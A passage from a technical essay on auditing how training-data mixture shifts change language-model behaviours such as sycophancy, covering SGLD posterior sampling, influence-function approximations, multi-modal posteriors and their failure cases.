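These shortcuts cause errors that remain no matter how much data the auditor uses to fit the matrices. The method also covers only linear and convolutional layers. Kreer and colleagues found that repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because the Fisher information depends on which outputs the model happens to produce.

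Another method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC approximation and refines the answer, but it needs hundreds of extra steps per query. GradSim ignores the curvature and only compares gradients. TrackStar compresses each example's gradient and stores it. This made it possible to cover the whole 160-billion-token pretraining set of an 8-billion-parameter model, but an index of this kind can take up to 87 terabytes.

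### What the computation costs

EK-FAC requires a lot of computation to fit and invert its matrices before computing the first influence. After that, each new query takes relatively little work. Sampling has no fitting stage, but every draw requires running the network on all the training examples and queries of interest.

Kreer and colleagues compared sampling with EK-FAC on a machine with four A100 chips, using Pythia models of several sizes. They estimated the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 pairs of prompts and completions. Sampling used 2,000 draws, which required 836,000 passes through the network, while EK-FAC fitted its matrices on a million sequences. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of chip memory. EK-FAC also stored 41 gibibytes of fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On an image classifier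 with two million parameters, where fitting is quick, EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling.

Sampling has an advantage in the language-model benchmark because the time spent on fitting is spread over only 18 queries. An audit looks similar, with a few behaviours and a few sources. But the timings exclude the search for good sampler settings, which Kreer and colleagues say could take up most of the total time.

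Suppose the auditor of a large model measures the loss on 10 million tokens at each of 2,000 draws, spread across five sources. That is 20 billion tokens, or 1% of a two-trillion-token pretraining run. Measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so the measurements would take roughly 0.3% of the computation used for pretraining. Writing and judging replies would add to this. The computation for the measurements grows in proportion to the number of draws, however, and 600,000 draws would take as much as another pretraining run.

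Published experiments have stayed well below that scale. In conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters among the limits of their method, and name the choice of settings as an open question. Wang and colleagues have since used a larger model, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 H200 chips at a time, for up to five days per model, on models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters. They needed this much computing partly because they measured the response of up to 410 separate parts of each network, whereas an audit of behaviour requires only the whole network's score.

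In most of their language experiments, Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. They added the other large layers for the speed comparison. If a source affects flattery mainly through weights that the sampler holds fixed, the estimate will miss that effect.

### When a rare behaviour meets a small source

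A sample covariance from a limited number of draws is partly noise. If φ and ΔL have a weak correlation r across the posterior, the estimate reaches twice its standard error only after about 4/r² independent draws. That is 1,600 draws for a correlation of 0.05 and 40,000 for a correlation of 0.01.

Rare behaviours make this worse. If 1% of the sampled networks deceive users in a particular test and the rest never do, the auditor would expect four deceptive networks in 400 draws. The whole estimate would depend on whether those four predict a source unusually well or badly. Their average loss difference would have to be one standard deviation from the overall average to reach twice the standard error. A score that varies smoothly, such as the log-probability gap between a deceptive and an honest reply, would let all 400 networks contribute.

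A small source adds two problems. First, the model has had little training on it, so the loss on that source may vary widely between sampled networks for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, which lowers the correlation. Second, if the auditor has only 50 documents from the source, the covariance applies only to those 50. Running the chains longer reduces the sampling noise, but it can't show whether other documents from the same source would have a different effect.

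Successive draws from a chain also resemble one another, so 400 draws may contain much less information than 400 independent networks. Gordon and colleagues run each chain for 55 to 200 steps between draws to reduce this resemblance. Hitchcock and colleagues compute a separate estimate from each chain and take the standard error from the spread of those estimates, which accounts for the resemblance if each chain is long enough. But with only four chains, the standard error is itself uncertain, so if the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval has to extend 3.2 standard errors either side of the average instead of the usual two.

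### Errors that more draws cannot remove

SGLD samples the intended distribution exactly only as its step size approaches zero. According to *Isotropic SGD* (2020), such methods are guaranteed to converge to the true posterior only if the step size shrinks towards zero or the gradient noise satisfies conditions that are hard to verify for deep networks. Tiny steps make the chain slow, so in practice researchers use a constant step size and accept some bias.

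For a quadratic loss with one weight, the bias has an exact formula. Let A = nβλ + γ be the total curvature that the sampler faces. The correct variance of the samples is 1/A, but SGLD with exact gradients gives

variance = (1/A) · 1/(1 − ηA/4)

Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD with η = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 300. These settings inflate the variance by only 8% along a flat direction, but by 82% along a direction with curvature 50. Beyond a curvature of about 123, the steps overshoot and the weights diverge. Random batches add more noise, which the formula leaves out. The bias therefore exaggerates effects that pass through the most sharply curved directions.

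Small steps cause the opposite error. A chain needs about 2/(ηγ) steps before its position along a flat direction no longer depends much on where it started. In Kreer and colleagues' speed comparison, plain SGLD would need about 1,300 steps, but each chain ran for only 500. A plain SGLD chain would have stayed too close to the checkpoint along flat directions, and the estimates would have understated effects that depend on those directions. Kreer and colleagues found that RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight, gave better results over a wider range of settings, so their actual chains may have explored more than this calculation suggests.

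For the image classifier, Kreer and colleagues tried 20 combinations of nβ and γ. After they discarded the first 100 steps of each chain, accuracy was similar whenever the loss along the chain had settled. In a language-model test, accuracy depended strongly on the settings, and they report the best result from a wide search. They judged each setting by comparing its predictions with 100 retrained models. An auditor who can't retrain the model can't choose settings this way.

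The settings might even change the sign of an effect. In one of their image examples, the sampling method found that training on oranges helped the classifier recognise a lemon, while EK-FAC found that it hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different resolutions. Training on oranges could help a network learn what fruit looks like, but make lemons harder to recognise once the network distinguishes between fruits, and nβ would affect which effect the sampler detects. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, an audit could find that forum text raises flattery at one value of nβ and lowers it at another.

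### What the consistency result covers

The theory defines sensitivity for the distribution that the training examples came from, but even a perfect sampler would have only the auditor's examples to work with. Elliott and Murfet report a theorem from a companion paper showing that, as nβ grows without limit and β shrinks to zero, the covariance computed from the data converges to the covariance for the underlying distribution, and its average error also goes to zero.

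The theorem gives no estimate of the error for a finite data set. Current experiments use a very small β, as the theorem requires, but their nβ is between 3 and a few thousand, which is far from the theorem's other limit. The theorem also concerns exact posterior averages, so it doesn't cover the errors of SGLD.

The theorem matters for claims about new text from the same sources, such as another billion tokens from the same forums. An auditor who only wants to reweight the examples in a particular training set doesn't need it, because the formula for example weights is exact at any nβ.

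### Replacing the posterior with plain noise

If the penalty dominates the loss, the samples may be little more than random noise around the checkpoint. Gordon and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M by setting nβ to zero. The loss then has no influence on the chain, which samples a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction.

The researchers used 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile. For each token, they estimated how 32 parts of the network would respond if that token had more weight in the training data. An algorithm then grouped tokens with similar responses. It found 510 clusters using the sampled posterior and 288 using the Gaussian. The Gaussian clusters were also smaller, averaging 567 tokens instead of 976, and less varied. Clustering with the sampled posterior separated opening quotation marks from closing ones, but clustering with the Gaussian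 did not.

The loss therefore affects the results even at nβ = 3 and γ = 300. By the shrinkage formula, it can do so only along directions with a curvature of roughly 100 or more, so these steep directions seem to carry much of the information in the clusters.

This comparison is weak, though, because Gordon and colleagues did not test the natural alternative, a Gaussian that is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. The damped influence function is based on that distribution. Their result therefore doesn't show that sampling beats a good approximation of the curvature. They also acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality, and finding more clusters does not establish that the estimated responses are correct. Their scores measured how parts of the network contribute to its loss, not how the model behaves towards users.

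The same procedure found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358 in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be harder with more weights, that distances between the longer lists of responses may be noisier, or that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the clusters. Only the first would be a failure of the sampler, and the experiment can't be used to distinguish between the three explanations.

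## When the posterior has several modes

If a penalty keeps the chain near one checkpoint, the chain samples only one mode of the posterior. Other modes may contain networks that fit the data almost as well but behave differently, and a small change in the training mixture can make those networks more probable than those near the checkpoint. The local estimate does not account for this kind of change.

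### Change within modes and movement between them

Let P_j be the posterior probability of mode j, φ_j the average behaviour score of its networks, and Δ_j their average loss difference. The overall average score is ΣP_jφ_j. A mixture shift can change this average by altering the scores within modes or by moving probability between modes.

The covariance formula gives both rates. Within mode j, the average score changes at the rate −nβ Cov_j[φ, ΔL], where the covariance covers only that mode's networks. To find the rate for P_j, take a score that equals one inside mode j and zero everywhere else. Its average is P_j, and the formula gives −nβP_j(Δ_j − ⟨ΔL⟩). The product rule combines the two:

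d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Σ P_j Cov_j[φ, ΔL] − nβ Σ P_j (φ_j − ⟨φ⟩)(Δ_j − ⟨ΔL⟩)

This split is the law of total covariance. The first sum is the change within modes, and the second is the change from probability moving between them. With two modes, A and B, the second sum is P_A P_B (φ_B − φ_A)(Δ_B − Δ_A).

A chain that stays in mode A estimates −nβ Cov_A[φ, ΔL]. The auditor can learn from this estimate how mode A responds, but nothing about the other modes or movement between modes.

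### An example with two modes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Networks in mode A are sycophantic on 5% of the test prompts and networks in mode B on 60%, with no variation inside either mode. Both modes fit the current data equally well, but B occupies a much smaller region of weights, so it holds only 1% of the posterior. The loss on each added example is 0.5 nats lower for B's networks than for A's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), so B's networks give the example about 1.65 times the probability that A's do. The value of nβ is 1,000.

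The average sycophancy rate starts at 5.55%. The full derivative is 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.55 × 0.5, or about 2.7 points of sycophancy for each percentage point of data replaced. All of it comes from probability moving between the modes. A chain that stays in mode A gives an estimate of exactly zero, because the rate doesn't vary there.

The true response is much larger than either figure. A shift of size h multiplies the odds of mode B by exp(nβ × 0.5 × h). At h = 0.01 the log-odds rise by 5, which moves the odds from 1:99 to about 3:2. Mode B then holds 60% of the posterior, and the average rate rises by 32 points, about 12 times what the derivative predicts.

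| Data replaced | Share of mode B | Average sycophancy rate | Prediction from the full derivative | Prediction from a chain in mode A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 60.0% | 38.0% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 5.0% |

Each time h grows by 1/(nβ × 0.5), here 0.2 percentage points, the odds of mode B increase by a factor of e, about 2.7. B's share rises from 10% to 90% in only a few such steps, as h goes from 0.48% to 1.36%. The derivative gives a good approximation only for changes in h much smaller than one step, and the step size is inversely proportional to nβ.

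The local estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose each percentage point of added data lowers the sycophancy rate within mode A by one point. The auditor would report that the data reduce it, although replacing 1% of the mixture would still raise the average rate by about 32 points.

Sampling the whole posterior would not always help. Suppose instead that the modes occupy regions of equal size, B's loss on the current data is 0.001 nats higher than A's, and nβ is 100,000. The log-odds of B are then −100, so its share of the posterior is about 4 in 10^44. No sampler would draw a network from B, and the exact derivative is effectively zero. Yet B overtakes A once the developer replaces 0.2% of the data, because its 0.5-nat advantage on the new examples makes up for its 0.001-nat deficit on the rest. Nearly the whole shift from A to B happens as the share of data replaced changes by a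 hundredth of a percentage point.

### Modes that are copies of one another

Most neural networks have a huge number of modes that don't affect an audit's result. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Ten hidden units in one layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each order is a separate point in weight space. These relabelled copies have equal scores and equal losses on every text, so the between-mode sum is zero and a chain that stays in one copy gives the complete answer.

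Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, deals with copies by analysing only quantities that depend on a model's predictions, not on how its weights are arranged. This includes a refusal rate but excludes a single weight. It also excludes a projection on an internal direction that the auditor extracted from one network, because reordering the hidden units changes the projection but not the replies. Averaging such a projection over all the copies would be meaningless, so the chain staying in one copy is an advantage when measuring it.

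Modes that aren't copies can also be harmless for a particular audit. Rebaudo, Fasano and colleagues point out in *Contributed Discussion*, a comment on a study of clustering models, that robustness matters only for the quantity or decision the analyst cares about. Two modes with the same sycophancy rate but different refusal rates cause no trouble in an audit of sycophancy, though they could make an audit of refusal unreliable.

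Modes with equal loss are not necessarily interchangeable. Langmore, Dikovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Inverse Problems; Ill-Conditioning and Multi-Modality*, remark that if a model is used only to generate data, getting stuck in one of many modes is fine as long as the outputs have the same distribution. For an audit, those outputs must include replies to the test prompts, because two language models could predict web text equally well and still respond differently to prompts unlike nearly all of it.

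In Langmore and colleagues' own application, the modes do differ. They infer the temperature and velocity of a fusion plasma from the light it emits. In one case, an unexpected pollutant gives the spectrum two peaks, but their model can produce only one, so the posterior has five modes. In one mode, the plasma is so hot that a single wide peak covers both observed peaks. Two more modes each match one of the peaks, with different velocities. The last two place the modelled peak outside the measured range, one on each side. A sampler that stayed in any one of these modes would give a precise answer without revealing the other four.

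### A failure of the linear approximation in statistics

The same problem arises in clustering. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies models that infer the number of clusters from the data. The prior in these models works like breaking a stick. The first cluster takes a random fraction of the stick, the second takes a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The distribution chosen for those fractions affects how many clusters the model finds.

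An analyst can fit an approximate posterior by optimisation and then use a derivative to calculate how the optimum would move if the prior changed. If a different optimum is better under the new prior, a thorough refit will find it, but the derivative will only describe how the original optimum moves.

In a published comment on the paper, Griffin and Kalli gave an example in which the linear approximation failed to extrapolate, and proposed analysing sensitivity separately at several local modes. In their rejoinder, Giordano and colleagues accepted the failure and called the proposal promising. They suggested also computing a second-order approximation of the evidence lower bound (ELBO) at each mode, to find out when the ranking of the modes changes. Their optimisation maximises the ELBO, which is a lower bound on the log of the total probability that the model gives the data.

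This addition matters in the two-mode example because the added data affect sycophancy only by changing the ranking of A and B. Separate analyses of A and B would correctly show no effect within either one.

The rejoinder also contains a derivative that fails badly on a posterior with two modes, although Giordano and colleagues don't present it that way. An analyst who summarises a posterior by its mean can use the derivative to estimate how far away the median is. It equals the probability above the mean minus the probability below it, so it can never exceed one. Suppose that 40% of the posterior lies near 0 and 60% near 100. The mean is about 60 and the median about 100, so the true difference is about 40, but the derivative gives 0.2.

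### Diagnostics that miss unvisited modes

Standard checks on a sampler or an approximation use the draws it produced, so they can pass even when those draws miss most of the posterior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) describe this weakness in their own diagnostic in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. The diagnostic draws samples from an approximate posterior, divides the true density by the approximate density at each one, and measures how heavy the upper tail of these ratios is with a number called k̂. A k̂ above 0.7 means that the approximation is unreliable.

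In one example, a posterior has 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in a narrow peak at 3. A bell-shaped approximation fits only one of the peaks. If it fits the one at 3, the ratio of the posterior density to the approximation's density is 0.2 at every sample. Constant ratios have no heavy tail, so k̂ is zero, which indicates a perfect fit even though the approximation misses 80% of the posterior.

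The diagnostic sometimes detects a missing mode. In a cancer data set with 7,129 features and 72 observations, the approximation missed one mode of a parameter, and k̂ was 9.8. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues say that a mode missing from one parameter usually distorts the joint fit enough for the diagnostic to detect it. They propose a second test, which repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and refits the model. This test can reveal missing modes because it doesn't start from the approximation's own samples. For a language model, each repetition would require another training run.

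Comparing several chains is a more common check. The statistic R̂ measures how much the chains differ from one another, relative to the variation within each. Langmore and colleagues use it along with a measure of effective sample size that falls when the chains have different means. Both work if the chains start in different modes. In local sampling, every chain starts at the same checkpoint, so the chains can all miss the same mode and still give matching results.

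Running the chains for longer doesn't solve this either. In one of Langmore and colleagues' toy problems, each of M measurements fits two values equally well, which creates 2^M modes, or about a million for 20 measurements. The probability of escaping from a mode is below exp(−(1+σ²)/σ²), where σ is the measurement noise. For σ = 0.1, this upper bound is about 1 in 10^44.

Elliott and Murfet encountered this problem while simulating a magnet as a 20 × 20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down. A wall with a small gap divides the grid, and they measured the covariance between one spin and the total of the 200 spins in its half. As they lowered the temperature, the covariance grew until nearly all the spins aligned, then collapsed towards zero. The collapse was an artefact, because the simulation got stuck in one direction and never recorded a flip. In the true distribution, the aligned grid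 is equally likely to point up or down, so the spin and its half would flip together and the covariance would be close to 200. They draw a parallel with sampling a neural network's posterior within a single basin.

### Peaks near a transition

Plummer found that posterior fluctuations grow near a change in structure, which could make them a warning sign. He varied the inverse temperature β from values where the prior dominates to values where the data dominate, and sampled three small models at each step. For each model, he tracked a number that describes its structure and multiplied that number's variance by β.

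One model was a network with ten hidden units, trained to imitate another network. Plummer measured each unit's strength s_j as the product of the sizes of its input and output weights, and defined the effective number of units as (Σs_j)²/Σs_j². Two equally strong units give an effective number of 2, and two units with strengths 3 and 1 give 1.6. As β rose, redundant units became inactive and the effective number fell. The scaled variance of the effective number peaked where networks with different numbers of active units coexisted. The other two models, a mixture of two bell curves and a regression with a low-rank matrix, also had peaks near their transitions.

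Plummer calls the scaled variance a susceptibility, but Baker and colleagues use that name for a different quantity, the covariance with ΔL. Plummer also changed the temperature, not the data. The two quantities are related. Since no correlation exceeds 1, a behaviour can respond strongly to a mixture shift only if the score or the loss difference varies a lot across the posterior.

The two-mode example has such a peak. Between the current mixture and the one where the modes are equally probable, the standard deviation of the sycophancy rate rises from 5.5 to 27.5 points, and the derivative rises from 2.7 to 69 points per percentage point of data. An auditor who could sample both modes would have some warning, since the derivative is already 7.2 after a shift of 0.2%. A histogram of the sampled scores would also help, because two separate clusters are more direct evidence of two modes than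 a large variance, which one broad mode can also produce.

A chain confined to mode A would show none of this, because its variance is zero at every mixture. With nβ at 100,000, even a perfect sampler would show almost no warning before the jump. The absence of a peak is therefore weak evidence that no transition is near.

Plummer describes his experiments as illustrative and says that sampling at many temperatures can take a lot of computation for large models. He describes the posterior in his mixture experiment as settling on one of two mirror-image modes when β is high. But if the prior treats the two modes alike, the exact posterior gives them equal probability at every β, so only the sampler can have settled on one. This objection doesn't affect the peak, because he tracked a quantity that has the same value in both modes.

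### Searching for other modes

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues recommend starting from several points more spread out than the posterior. For a language model, the natural starting points are independently trained networks. If training ends in mode B 1% of the time, ten runs have about a 10% chance of reaching it at least once, and 300 runs have about a 95% chance.

An auditor can improve these odds by exaggerating the change in the mixture. In the two-mode example, B holds 99.6% of the posterior once 2% of the data is new. If training roughly follows the posterior, a single run on that mixture will probably end in B. The auditor can then continue training that network on the current mixture to check whether B is still a separate mode there and whether its behaviour persists.

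Researchers usually pool the draws from all their chains, which can give the wrong derivative even when the chains have found both modes. If one chain is in A and another of equal length is in B, the pooled sample gives the modes equal probability, and the estimated derivative would be 69 points per percentage point of data instead of 2.7. The auditor needs to weight each chain by the probability of its mode, which the chains alone don't provide.

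Tempering can in principle supply these weights. Langmore and colleagues use replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, which runs copies of the chain at several temperatures and occasionally swaps their states. The posterior is flatter at high temperatures, so a chain there can cross between modes, and the swaps pass states from those modes down to the chain at the temperature of interest. Suppose that every path from A to B passes through networks whose loss is 0.1 nats higher than that of the networks in the modes. At nβ = 1,000 those networks are e^100 times less probable than the ones in the modes, but at nβ = 50 they are only e^5 times less probable.

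The method accepts a swap with probability exp[(nβ₁ − nβ₂)(L₁ − L₂)], or always if this exceeds one, where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two chains' current networks. Suppose typical losses are 2.05 at nβ = 1,000 and 2.10 at nβ = 500. The probability is then e^−25, so the chains effectively never swap. If the second chain instead runs at nβ = 900 with a loss of 2.056, the probability is 55%. A larger network usually loses more accuracy for the same rise in temperature, so it needs more closely spaced chains.

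The auditor would also have to remove the penalty that holds each chain near the checkpoint, since otherwise the hot chains couldn't leave either. For a large language model, this looks like it would take too much compute. A chain hot enough to cross between distant modes may lose much of what the network learned, and cooling it would then amount to training the network again.

Auditors who already have draws from every mode, in the right proportions, can improve on the derivative without drawing new samples by reweighting each draw by exp(−nβhΔL) and recomputing the average. With 2,000 draws in the two-mode example, about 20 would come from B. Reweighting for a 1% shift would typically put B's share between 54% and 65%, close to the true 60%. If no draw comes from B, reweighting gives zero, as the local derivative does.

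### Comparing free energies

To predict a change of ranking, the auditor can estimate each mode's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised probability:

F_j(h) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_h(w)) π(w) dw, taken over mode j

Mode j's share of the posterior is exp(−F_j) divided by the sum of that quantity over all modes. Differentiating gives

dF_j/dh = nβΔ_j and d²F_j/dh² = −(nβ)² Var_j[ΔL]

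We can therefore estimate how each mode's free energy changes with the data by running a local chain in that mode. This is the sampling counterpart of tracking the ELBO at each mode, which Giordano and colleagues suggested.

Second-order terms are more useful when the auditor applies them to the log-odds of mode B than when they are applied directly to the average behaviour. For a 1% shift in the two-mode example, adding the second-order term to the average raises the predicted increase in sycophancy from 2.7 points to 9.4, still far below the actual 32. Beyond a shift of 1.1% the series diverges, so adding more terms would not help. The log-odds in this example are exactly linear in h, so a first-order approximation to them is correct at any shift. If ΔL also had a standard deviation of 0.1 nats within mode B, the second-order term would add 0.5 to the log-odds at h = 0.01, and B's share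 would be about 71% instead of 60%.

The local chains do not give the free energy gap at the current mixture, which is 4.6 in the example. If the auditor's estimate of this gap is off by up to one unit in either direction, the predicted share of B after a 1% shift could be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

Plummer discusses a criterion called WBIC that could estimate the gap. It averages the total loss at an inverse temperature of 1/log n, which approximates the free energy for large n. Computing it separately in each mode would give each mode's free energy. With two trillion training tokens, this would require an nβ of about 70 billion, far above the values in published experiments. The large-sample theory behind WBIC also omits terms of order one, and an error of that size is enough to spoil the prediction.

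Which mode dominates can also depend on nβ. In the theory that Elliott and Murfet summarise, a mode's free energy is roughly n times the loss of its best network plus λ log n. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the region of good networks shrinks as the data accumulate. Suppose mode B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than mode A, but a λ that is larger by 10. With 1,000 examples, A dominates because its free energy is lower by 59 units. Above about 9,100 examples, B has the lower free energy and dominates instead. Lowering nβ has much the same effect as having fewer examples, so an auditor who uses nβ = 1,000 may study a mode that would hardly matter at the real size of the training set.

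### When one mode is enough

There is a good argument for localisation, because an audit usually concerns a particular trained model that people use, rather than an average over networks that nobody has built. The posterior is also only a stand-in for training, so the probability it gives a distant mode may be a poor guide to where training would go.

This defence works when the developer plans to keep training the same checkpoint on a slightly different mixture. In the two-mode example, a network in mode A that trains further with 1% of new data will normally stay in A, even though B now holds 60% of the posterior. Its sycophancy rate stays at 5%, so the local estimate of zero change is correct.

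Even then, a larger shift can remove the mode. For example, a network with one weight w might have the loss (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1. If a mixture shift adds −cw to the loss, it favours positive weights. As c grows, the left-hand minimum moves slowly to the right, at first much as the local derivative predicts. When c passes 0.385, that minimum disappears, and further training moves the weight to about 1.15.

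The defence is much weaker if the developer intends to train a new model from scratch, because the new run need not end in the old mode. Early training may determine which mode it reaches, and the changed data are present from the first step. A local estimate of zero therefore does not guarantee that the new model will behave like the old one. A guarantee about every nearby mixture is even harder to give, because the auditor would have to rule out every mode that any of those mixtures could make the most probable.

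## From a derivative to a real change of mixture

Giordano and colleagues consider a derivative useful only if analysts can compute it accurately enough, interpret it easily and, above all, extrapolate from it to changes of a realistic size. Noise limits how accurately an auditor can compute the sensitivity of a training mixture, and a worst case is hard to interpret if the neighbourhood includes mixtures that no developer would use. Extrapolation can fail even when the retrained model stays in the same mode. Giordano and colleagues mostly checked it by refitting their models and comparing the results. In some problems, such as removing observations from a large data set, analysts can instead prove that extrapolation works by bounding the second derivative.

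### Shifts of a realistic size

In the earlier example with four hypothetical networks, moving a fraction h of the data to forum text gives an average flattery score of exactly 40 + 10 tanh(5h) percent. The derivative is nearly exact for a 5% shift. For a 20% shift, it predicts a rise of 10 points, but the true rise is 7.6. The response flattens because the most flattering network already has 78% of the probability at a 20% shift.

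The usual correction adds the second-order term, h²/2 times the second derivative. Here the second derivative is zero at the current mixture, so the correction changes nothing. Adding the third-order term gives 6.7 points, which is too low.

The number nβ · h · SD(ΔL), where SD is the standard deviation across the posterior, gives an auditor some warning that the derivative may be inaccurate. It measures how much the shift changes the logarithms of the networks' relative probabilities. It is 0.35 for the 5% shift and 1.4 for the 20% shift. When it is well below one, the derivative's error is usually small compared with the spread of the behaviour score. The derivative can still be accurate when the number is larger. In the one-weight model, for example, it predicts the change in the average weight exactly for any shift.

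When several shares change at once, the second-order approximation is

change in ⟨φ⟩ ≈ Σ_k δ_k S_k + ½ Σ_j Σ_k δ_j δ_k S_jk

S_k = −nβ Cov[φ, L_k]

S_jk = (nβ)² ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(L_j − ⟨L_j⟩)(L_k − ⟨L_k⟩)⟩

Here δ_k is the change in source k's share and L_k is the loss on that source. For two different sources j and k, S_jk is their interaction, or how much adding one changes the effect of adding the other. Five sources have four free shares, so there are four first derivatives and ten second derivatives to estimate.

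Interactions between data sources matter in pretraining, at least for prediction loss. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed 512 tiny models from the RegMix project, each trained on a different mixture of 17 parts of the Pile. They fitted the validation loss with one term for each source and one for the product of each pair of shares. Code, court documents and scientific papers looked unhelpful on their own, but lowered the loss when combined with web text. In an equal blend of web text and papers from a preprint server, the interaction lowers the fitted loss by 0.66. Of the 63 interactions kept in the fit, 51 lowered the loss and 12 raised it. An auditor who measures the effect of code in a mixture with little web text could therefore be wrong about its effect in a mixture with a lot.

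### Sources missing from the mixture

If a source is absent from the current mixture, its share can rise but not fall, so it has only a one-sided derivative. The covariance formula still gives that derivative, because it needs only each network's loss on a sample of the new text. Even at a mixture that minimises flattery, this derivative can be positive, because the source's share can't fall below zero.

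Some ways of describing a change to the mixture can't add an absent source. For example, a share of zero is still zero after a 10% increase. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* multiplies the original prior by a factor at each point, so its method can't put probability where the original prior has none. Reweighting text by a classifier's rating has the same limitation. Moving a fraction h of the data to a new distribution can add an absent source, because the new distribution can include it.

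The response may also bend sharply near zero, because the first documents in an unfamiliar format can teach a model more than later ones. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas for predicting a model's loss from its mixture. One, BiMix, sums terms of the form A_k p_k^(−α_k), whose slope becomes infinite as the share p_k approaches zero. With α_k = 0.1, raising a share from 0.01% to 0.1% reduces its term by 21%, as much as raising it from 1% to 10%. The log-linear law, c + exp(Σ A_k p_k), has a finite slope at zero. BiMix fitted best with 25 training runs and the log-linear law with 75 or more, so a small experiment may not show whether a derivative at zero is usable.

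### Following the derivative along a path

An auditor could estimate the derivative at several points along the way instead of extrapolating far from a single one. Hitchcock and colleagues have published estimates of this kind. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which a chain of occupied sites connects the bottom to the top. The training data mixed grids with occupation rates from 0.35 to 0.6. They then estimated the susceptibility at different rates, each time using a posterior based only on the loss at that rate.

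The covariance formula holds at every mixture, so integrating it gives the exact change:

⟨φ⟩_h − ⟨φ⟩_0 = −nβ ∫₀ʰ Cov_s[φ, ΔL] ds

Cov_s is the covariance under the posterior for a shift of size s. Hitchcock and colleagues did not integrate their estimates, but the four-network example shows how an auditor could benefit from doing so. In that example, the derivative, in points per complete move to forum text, is 50 at the current mixture, 39.3 after a 10% shift and 21.0 after a 20% shift. Combining these with Simpson's rule, a standard way to approximate an integral, gives a predicted rise of 7.61 points for the 20% shift, compared with a true rise of 7.62.

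With a localised posterior, however, the penalty keeps every chain near the checkpoint trained on the original mixture. In the one-weight model with γ/nβ = 1, the integral recovers only half of the true change, no matter how many points the auditor uses. The auditor could continue training at each new mixture and centre the penalty on the new weights, but the formula would no longer be exact because it would omit the effect of moving the centre.

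### Training follows a path

A posterior gives two identical examples the same influence, but a training run processes its data in some order and then stops. Suppose gradient descent trains the one-weight model on one example at a time with a step size of 0.01. Counting one example more heavily shifts the model's weight, and each later step removes 1% of that shift. After 100 steps 37% of the shift remains, and after 500 steps less than 1% does. A source that appears late in training can therefore affect the final model much more than the covariance implies.

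Unrolled differentiation takes this into account by following the effect of an example through each step of training. If r_t is the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to example k's weight in the training loss, then

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t − (η/B) ∇ℓ_k(w_t)

Here η is the step size, B is the batch size, I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term appears only when the batch contains example k.

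*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that this derivative approaches the classical influence function if training settles in a local minimum and certain other conditions hold. The two can still differ in directions where the loss is flat, and there the derivative depends on the history of the run. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions were about 90% correlated late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered. This supports using influence functions or a narrow posterior for long training runs, but pretraining may stop well before the weights settle.

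Mlodozeniec and colleagues also treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution over final models, and define influence as a change in that distribution. This resembles the Bayesian approach, with the results of real training in place of the posterior. In one toy problem, the example whose removal changed the distribution most was different from the one whose removal changed the average most. An audit of deception that tracks only the average could miss a similar change, because the average is 5% whether every run produces a model that deceives on 5% of prompts or one run in ten produces a model that deceives on 50% and the rest never deceive. The auditor can look for such a change with the samples already drawn, since the variance of the score changes at the rate −nβ Cov[(φ − ⟨φ⟩)², ΔL].

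### Differentiating a whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on the weights given to its training examples. The method then works backwards through the training run to compute the exact derivative of one score with respect to every example's weight. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the data and retrained with the same seed. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model, where existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the loss does not change linearly with the weights.

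For each score, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. At the price of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, that would be $8 million to $14 million per behaviour. One backward pass is enough for the average of a smooth score over any number of test prompts, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to estimate influences on many separate predictions from a few passes. Like the classical influence function, the method can't use a count of refusals. It also needs a smooth training procedure, in which a small change to the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard procedures are not smooth.

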